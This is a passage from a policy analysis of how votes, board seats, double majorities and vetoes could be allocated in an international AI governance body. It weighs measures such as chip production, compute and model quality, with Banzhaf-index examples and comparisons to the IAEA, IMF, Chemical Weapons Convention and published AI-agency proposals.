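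If votes were weighted by chip manufacturing, Taiwan would get nearly all of them, because its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Even the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns them into finished parts, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026). But most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory, so an organization of states would have to decide whether anybody could cast those votes.

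The Netherlands would get few votes on any measure of volume, yet the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he looked at has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A state that is home to one of these AI supply chain companies can hold up everyone else. So can China, which has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

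A formula could count each of these positions separately. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each of 47 countries and territories supplies. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is supplied from within Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are supplied from within Vietnam. Switzerland would therefore want the formula to count headquarters, and Vietnam would want it to count factories. The members would also have to decide how much weight to give a rare-earth mine relative to a company like ASML. The IAEA's experts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they agreed on a list of nuclear indicators but not on any weights.

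### Models and money

According to a chart that Dror Poleg compiled from Epoch's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The two countries are much closer in model quality than in compute. The website *US vs China*, quoting Stanford's index, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

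There is no obvious way to turn that gap into votes. The two countries would have almost equal votes if votes were proportional to the score of each country's best model, but the United States would have all of them if only the leading country got votes.

Weighting votes by investment would give the opposite result, because American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's. That figure excludes government spending, which would probably narrow the gap. Revenue would also favour the United States, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Spending is easy to add up, but a country that built similar models for less money would get fewer votes.

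### An example with 100 votes

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 votes, China has 20 and ten other members have one each. The table gives each member's Banzhaf index, its share of the cases in which one member's vote changes the result.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | US index | China's index | Index of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | The US alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
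| 71 | The US with any other member | 99.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 75 | The US with China or any five others | 50.2% | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 80 | The US with China or all ten others | 49.8% | 49.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 81 to 90 | The US and China together | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95 | The US and China with any five others | 25.2% | 25.2% | 5.0% |

If a decision needs 70 votes or fewer, the United States can pass it alone, and the other eleven members' votes make no difference. If it needs 71 to 80, the United States needs support from other members, but not necessarily from China, so the value of China's 20 votes depends on the exact threshold. At 71, they are worth no more than another member's single vote, because any partner will do. At 80, the United States needs either China or all ten other members.

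When the threshold is above 80 and no higher than 90, the United States and China can pass a decision together and either can block one, so the other ten members have no power. The two need another member's support only when the threshold is above 90.

The index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, which is unrealistic for two rivals. If the rivals disagree on most questions, hardly anything can pass when a decision needs more than 80 votes. At a threshold of 75, the United States would have to win over five small members to pass anything its rival opposed, which would give those members more influence than 3.8% each suggests.

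The two powers can form an exclusive pair only because China has more votes than the ten others combined. If votes were based on Epoch's estimates of compute, the United States would have 72, China 10 and everyone else 18. China could then block a decision alone only if passing it took more than 90 votes, but the two powers' 82 votes would not be enough to meet that threshold. With a threshold of 85, as at the IMF, the United States would have a veto and China wouldn't.

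### Basic votes, caps and compression

Founders could reduce the gap with equal basic votes, a cap on any member's share, or an exponent like the 0.95 in the IMF's formula. The next table shows how each method would change the split of 70, 20 and ten single votes, as percentages of the total.

| Rule | US | China | Each other member | Whose support the US needs for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
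| No adjustment | 70 | 20 | 1 | Nobody's |
| Basic votes at 5.5% of the total, as at the IMF | 66.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 | Nobody's |
| Basic votes at one third of the total | 49.4 | 16.1 | 3.4 | Any one member's |
| Cap of 40% | 40 | 40 | 2 | China's or six others' |
| Exponent of 0.95 | 67.5 | 20.5 | 1.2 | Nobody's |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 36.6 | 19.6 | 4.4 | China's or four others' |

The IMF's own basic-vote share and exponent would make little difference here. The American majority would end only if basic votes made up about a third of the total or the exponent fell to about 0.67.

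Capping the American share of the vote at 40% would double China's share. Ignoring every American vote above 40 would not be enough, because the United States would still have 40 of the remaining 70 votes, or 57%. To hold it to 40% of the total, the organization would have to cut it to 20 votes, the same as China, and each country would then have 40%. Intelsat's later 40% cap on the American share did not have this problem, because no other member's share was nearly as large.

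An exponent of 0.5 moves votes from the United States to the ten small members and barely changes China's share, which stays close to 20%. But it doesn't help a country without compute, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. In an organization with 190 members, most would have almost no compute and would depend entirely on basic votes.

Under each rule that ends the American majority, the other eleven members could together outvote the United States. In return, the United States would probably ask for a special-majority requirement so that it could keep a veto.

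### Whose capability it is

At the IMF, the government that casts the votes also pays the quota. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. If votes were weighted by compute, the US government would therefore cast votes based on compute that it doesn't own. It could vote for a limit on training and then fail to get the limit through Congress, or lose a court challenge by the companies.

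Companies also build and rent data centres abroad. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the United States could claim the votes for it as the owner's home, Malaysia as the host and China as the user's home. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner and warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

The choice would make a large difference to China. Chinese customers are renting the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad this year and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. This year's amount is already about half the compute China itself had at the end of 2025. Counting by location is the most practical option because inspectors can visit a building, but it would let a few companies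 move votes between countries by choosing where to build.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to frontier capability because, as Epoch AI points out, top frontier labs don't use most of it. A country could earn votes for data centres that have never been used to train a frontier model.

Counting models would avoid that problem, but public rankings cover only the models companies have released. A company may be using a stronger one internally, and Belfield writes that until recently governments learned about new frontier models only when companies announced them or chose to give advance notice. To get credit for an unreleased model, a government would have to let foreign testers examine it, and might prefer to keep it secret and lose the votes. A government that wanted the votes badly enough could instead encourage its companies to train models to score well on the tests.

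### Votes that reward building

Under the original Montreal Protocol, votes depended partly on how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals each country used, so a country that cut its use lost influence. Votes tied to compute would have the same flaw in any organization that tried to limit frontier AI. A member that stopped building data centres would lose voting power to members that kept building, including on whether to extend the limit.

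Votes would probably be a weak direct incentive to build data centres. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so one percent is about 171,000. Epoch estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, and at that price one percent would cost about $13.5 billion. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, the same purchase would be only 0.3% of world capacity a year later. Companies build data centres because they expect to make money from them, and votes would add little to that incentive.

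Export controls are a bigger worry, because they would let one member limit another's votes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so on a rough calculation China's share of world compute would rise from about 12% to 25% if nothing else changed. The United States already restricts these sales for security reasons, and basing votes on compute would give it another reason to do so.

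The organization could instead count only compute that its inspectors had verified, so that a country would lose votes by hiding data centres. To get votes for smuggled chips, China would have to show them to inspectors, which could expose the suppliers. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

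### Capability growth and five-year reviews

The IMF and World Bank review members' shares about every five years. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow almost a hundredfold, and nearly all the world's AI computing power at one review would have been sold since the previous review.

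Countries' shares of compute stay the same if they all grow at the same rate, however fast that is. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, which is close to its present share of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share, about 11% when measured by power, will reach only about 15% by 2031.

But when compute is growing this fast, a small difference in growth rates soon changes each country's share. Suppose that China's compute in the 100-vote example triples every year while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. After five years, China's share would have risen from 20% to 38%, and the American share would have fallen from 70% to 54%. China would still have 20 votes until the members agreed to change the allocation.

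Basic votes would also quickly shrink as a share of the total if the founders fixed their number. Suppose basic votes started at 20% of the total, and members received all other votes at a fixed rate per chip. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, basic votes would fall to 7% after one year and 2% after two. The IMF made the same mistake in 1944, but its quotas grew so slowly that basic votes took decades to lose their share.

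Even the unit of measurement can go out of date between reviews. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as compute. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a formula that counted only eight-bit operations would have missed much of the growth. A count of training runs above a fixed size would also go out of date, because according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or more than a thousandfold every five years.

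The organization could recalculate votes automatically every year, but members would have to accept the results in advance, even if one of them lost a veto because a rival had opened a few data centres. IMF members have never agreed to such an arrangement.

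## Boards and double majorities for an AI organization

Reserved seats and double majorities avoid most of the measurement problems of weighted votes. The founders of an AI organization would only have to agree on which states count as leaders, not on whether the United States deserves 70 votes or 72. At present almost any test would pick the United States and China, but rules written for groups of seven or thirteen states work differently in a group of two.

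### What governments have created so far

The UN has two AI bodies, and neither can give orders. The General Assembly's resolution 79/325 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). In February 2026, it voted to approve the 40-member panel over strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The defeat had little effect on the United States because the Assembly's resolutions don't bind members.

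UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants something stronger, and in November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he had said in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Every nation can have a seat in a plenary body, but not on the executive board that would probably make the decisions about particular companies.

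Guterres was speaking in Shanghai at the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded outside the UN system. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business news service Yicai, said that China was the first country to approve it, that WAICO now had 38 founding members, and that China would keep working to get it running.

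A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua's announcements give no voting rule for the Council. The rule may not matter much yet, because RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these reports names the United States as a founder, so it has no vote in WAICO, and WAICO has no authority over American data centres.

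### Who would vote in the proposed organizations

Researchers have proposed more powerful organizations, some with much more detailed voting rules than others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license its own frontier developers and large data centres, and the organization would check that each country's laws and regulators met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

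Trager and colleagues propose a board with places for frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They suggest reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and expect the holders to change as other states catch up. This may be optimistic, because the IAEA's designations have hardly changed in almost seventy years. Trager and colleagues don't specify the number of seats or the threshold for a decision. They also leave open whether the organization should belong to the UN, because the Security Council's permanent members disagree about AI more than they do about nuclear weapons or aviation.

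Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It could inspect companies and data centres itself, which Trager and colleagues would mostly leave to national regulators. A separate treaty would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. These tasks resemble the IAEA's. If the founders also copied the IAEA's Board, a simple majority of governments could decide whether a particular company had broken the rules.

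Some critics replied that the nuclear powers of 1957 agreed on the danger, while governments today don't agree about AI. Belfield expects tests of new models to supply the evidence, and notes that the IAEA also started small, with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors.

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) contains the most detailed voting scheme. It proposes a treaty body under the UN that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorized development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Companies and civil society groups would vote alongside states in its General Assembly. The last two columns below apply the scheme to an invented membership of 192 states.

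| Voters | Base votes | Number in the example | Total base votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, states with advanced AI | 100 each | 2 | 200 |
| Tier 2 states | 50 each | 40 | 2,000 |
| Tier 3 states | 25 each | 150 | 3,750 |
| Companies and civil society | 200 between them | | 200 |

Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, or 4,100 of the 6,150 here. The 150 states in tier 3 could reach that with seven states from tier 2, even if both leading powers opposed the decision. Tier 1 states would also get extra votes for their "technological contributions", but Christoph's account of the voting system has no formula for them. The outcome depends almost entirely on how many extra votes these states get. The United States would need more than 2,925 to block a critical decision alone, even if no other member got any.

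Christoph also says no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the voting power. Taken literally, this would stop the Assembly from deciding anything, since every majority is a coalition with more than 40%. He presumably means standing alliances, but then somebody would have to decide whether, for example, the members of the European Union count as such an alliance.

In Christoph's proposal, an Executive Council of leading AI states, companies and rotating members would run the organization. He writes that it would use qualified majorities instead of vetoes, but elsewhere mentions its "usual consensus requirement", which would give every member a veto. He would also rely on the UN Security Council to act against states that refuse to comply, but the United States and China can each veto such action.

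Forethought, in a different note from its survey of voting structures, sketches a joint project to build AGI, modelled on the early Intelsat. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
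- Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%, whether or not they joined.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the shares, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would then have the required two-thirds of the votes by itself, but would still need five other founders to agree.

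This is a double majority, but China would not be included in the count of founders. Forethought leaves China off the founding list because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, but encourages China to join later. Four American allies could block a major decision together, while China could block one only by buying a large share of the votes or finding partners.

Members would also agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the organization voted to allow it. Forethought doesn't include approving a training run among its examples of major decisions, so the United States might be able to approve its own.

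### Frontier groups of two, three and four

Decisions of the Multilateral Fund need a majority of donors and a majority of recipients. The simplest way to adapt this rule to AI would be to require a majority of frontier states and a majority of all other states. Who has a veto would then depend on the number of frontier states, and China would have much more say if it were counted as one of them.

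| Frontier states | Needed for a majority in favour | Members who can block | Who can block if only a majority against counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Any 1 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | Any 2 | Any 2 |
| 4 | 3 | Any 2 | Any 3 |
| 5 | 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |

If the United States and China are the group's only members, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. Adding a third member ends both vetoes, because any two members can outvote the third.

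The last column shows the effect of a small change in wording. In the International Seabed Authority's Council, a decision passes unless a majority of any chamber opposes it. Under this rule, neither state in a two-member chamber could block a decision alone, because one vote against would only tie the chamber, but the two could block it together.

A third frontier state would probably be an ally of one of the two founders. If it were Britain or Japan, China would expect to lose most disputes by two votes to one, and could reasonably refuse to join on those terms. China might ask for a friendly fourth member to balance it. With four members a majority is three, so each pair could block the other, and the vetoes would belong to two rival camps instead of two countries.

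The organization would also need a rule for admitting new frontier states. If the whole board could admit them by a simple majority, it could add three to a group of two and give the newcomers a majority of the group. The United States and China would therefore want the treaty to fix the membership, or at least to give them a veto over additions. But a fixed list would go out of date if another country caught up or one of the two fell behind.

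### Three designs and three decisions

Suppose a board has 35 members, the size of the IAEA's, and the United States and China are the only frontier states on it. The founders could choose among three designs:

- **An IAEA-type board.** The two leading states have lasting seats but no veto, and a decision needs 18 votes.
- **A double majority.** A decision needs both frontier states and 17 of the other 33.
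- **A board with vetoes.** A decision needs 18 votes in total, and either leading state can veto it.

| Decision | IAEA-type board | Double majority | Board with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a technical standard | Can pass against both leading states | Needs both | Needs both |
| Find that an American company broke a rule | Passes unless the US finds 17 allies | The US can block it | The US can block it |
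| Halt a training run in the US | Passes unless the US finds 17 allies | The US can block it | The US can block it |

With only two frontier states, the double majority and the board with vetoes are almost the same. If both states vote in favour, a decision needs 17 of the other members under the double majority and 16 under the veto rule. The designs would differ much more with a third frontier state. China and the newcomer could then outvote the United States under the double majority, but with a veto the United States could still block decisions, however many frontier states there were.

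**Technical standards.** An IAEA-type board could adopt a standard for testing frontier models even if the United States and China, which build most of them, objected. The standard might still have some effect. Trager and colleagues point out that the United States can ban airlines from countries that don't meet international aviation standards. Other governments could restrict American or Chinese AI in the same way, but most of them buy their best models from those two countries and would cut off their own supply.

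If both leading states had vetoes, the board could adopt only what both accepted. This may be less of a problem for standards than for other decisions. The compute limits that Belfield compared in 2024 were similar in American, European and British rules and a draft Chinese law, although no organization required them to be. That agreement was fragile, since President Trump revoked the executive order containing the American limit in January 2025.

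On an IAEA-type board, the United States could lose a vote on a finding against an American company. Russia and China have repeatedly lost votes about Iran on the IAEA's Board, but those votes concerned another country's nuclear programme. A government would probably fight much harder to protect one of its own leading companies, and it could lobby the board's 34 other members.

Under the other two designs, the accused company's government could block the finding. Founders could bar a state from voting on its own companies. The UN Charter has a limited version of this rule, which requires Security Council members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are a party.

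Barring an accused state from voting has odd effects in a double majority. If the United States and China were the only frontier states, and the United States couldn't vote on an American company, China alone would decide the frontier states' vote. With three frontier states, both remaining states would have to agree, so one American ally could block the finding. The group would need at least four members before no single remaining state could decide or block the group's vote.

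**Halting a training run.** None of the designs gives the board the means to stop a training run by itself. If a government refused to carry out the order, the board could only ask other members to withhold trade or chips. The board would also have to act before the run finished, a deadline it doesn't face when setting standards. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train, so a board would have some time to act, but it could easily use all of it negotiating.

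In an emergency, Christoph would let the chair of the Executive Council and at least two deputy chairs order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous system, and the full Council would review the order within 48 hours. Another passage instead requires two-thirds of the available Council members to approve a shutdown, with a review within seven days. The first version is fast enough for an emergency, but it would let three people order an American or Chinese company to switch off a system before the company's government had a vote.

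Forethought would rely on hardware to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. The project would keep half of its data centres in the United States, with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If each leader could use one alone, New Zealand could stop a training run that the other eight founders wanted to continue. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock one. These measures would work only if American engineers couldn't disable the switches or copy a model before the project encrypted it.

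### Whether the leading states need a veto

Trager and colleagues argue that giving some states more influence can be worthwhile, even if this is less fair, because those states may otherwise not take part. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes for the same reason. An organization without the United States would have no authority over most of the world's AI compute, and the United States needs foreign partners less in AI than it did in Intelsat.

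The American objection to the UN's scientific panel supports this argument. If the United States opposes a panel that can only write reports, it is very unlikely to join a board that could halt American training runs by majority vote. But the objection suggests that a veto might not be enough to persuade it to join. The United States would have had little reason to want a veto over a panel with no power, so it probably objected to the panel itself.

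A veto may also prevent a damaging failure by letting the United States block an order it would otherwise defy. If the board ordered it to stop a run and the company carried on with its government's support, other states would learn that they could ignore the board too.

However, a veto protects the companies that most need supervision. If the United States and China could each block any finding against their own companies, the board could freely enforce its rules only against countries with less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

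The Security Council's permanent members accept something similar for nuclear weapons, which all five have and don't want others to acquire. Trager and colleagues also see some common interests in AI, such as preventing catastrophes and keeping smaller groups from threatening everyone. A board with vetoes could therefore still be useful to the United States and China. The other states would have to accept inspections from which the two leaders had exempted themselves, and some might agree only in return for chips or access to models.

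Two rivals could also use their vetoes to bargain. China might have no objection to a testing standard but refuse to approve it until the United States relaxed its limits on chip exports.

### Inspections that go ahead unless a vote stops them

A veto stops a board from acting, so its effect depends on what happens when the board does nothing. Founders could let inspectors work unless the board votes to stop them.

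The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for short-notice inspections. Any member can request an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the country that requested it nor the country under suspicion takes part in the decision. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rule is better evidence that governments will accept this arrangement than that it works.

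On the 35-member AI board, the United States would need 26 other members to keep inspectors out of an American data centre under a three-quarters threshold. Under a double majority, stopping an inspection would require a majority of the frontier states and a majority of the other members. The United States and China would both have to agree, so each could prevent the other from blocking an inspection of its own data centres. The two could still stop all inspections if a majority of the other members agreed.

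This might be easier to accept than a board that rules by majority, because each leading state would get as much as it gave. The main objection is the risk of spying. Trager and colleagues would leave most inspections to national regulators, partly because, they warn, some governments may see monitoring as a chance to learn what a rival's best companies can do.

Inspectors could also collect less information. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the model. This method would suit an automatic rule, since a government would have less reason to oppose each check.

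Penalties can also be automatic. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. The bans would then apply to any country that lost its certificate, unless governments acted together to prevent it. This would probably work better against a small country than against the United States. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to stop buying goods made with American AI, and many might change their laws instead. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others might weaken or abandon their own bans.

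Automatic rules also depend on the staff who apply them. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the one that won, agrees to reject it. The United States couldn't block rulings it disliked, but it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear cases. A state that couldn't stop an inspection might try to block the inspectors' budget. If the AI board needed a two-thirds majority to pass a budget, as the IAEA's does, 12 of its 35 members could block one.

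The length of a general pause in frontier training would depend on the same choice of default. Suppose the United States and China agree to a pause, and any later decision requires both their votes. If the pause continues until they vote to end it, either country can keep it in force, but if it expires unless they vote to renew it, either can end it.
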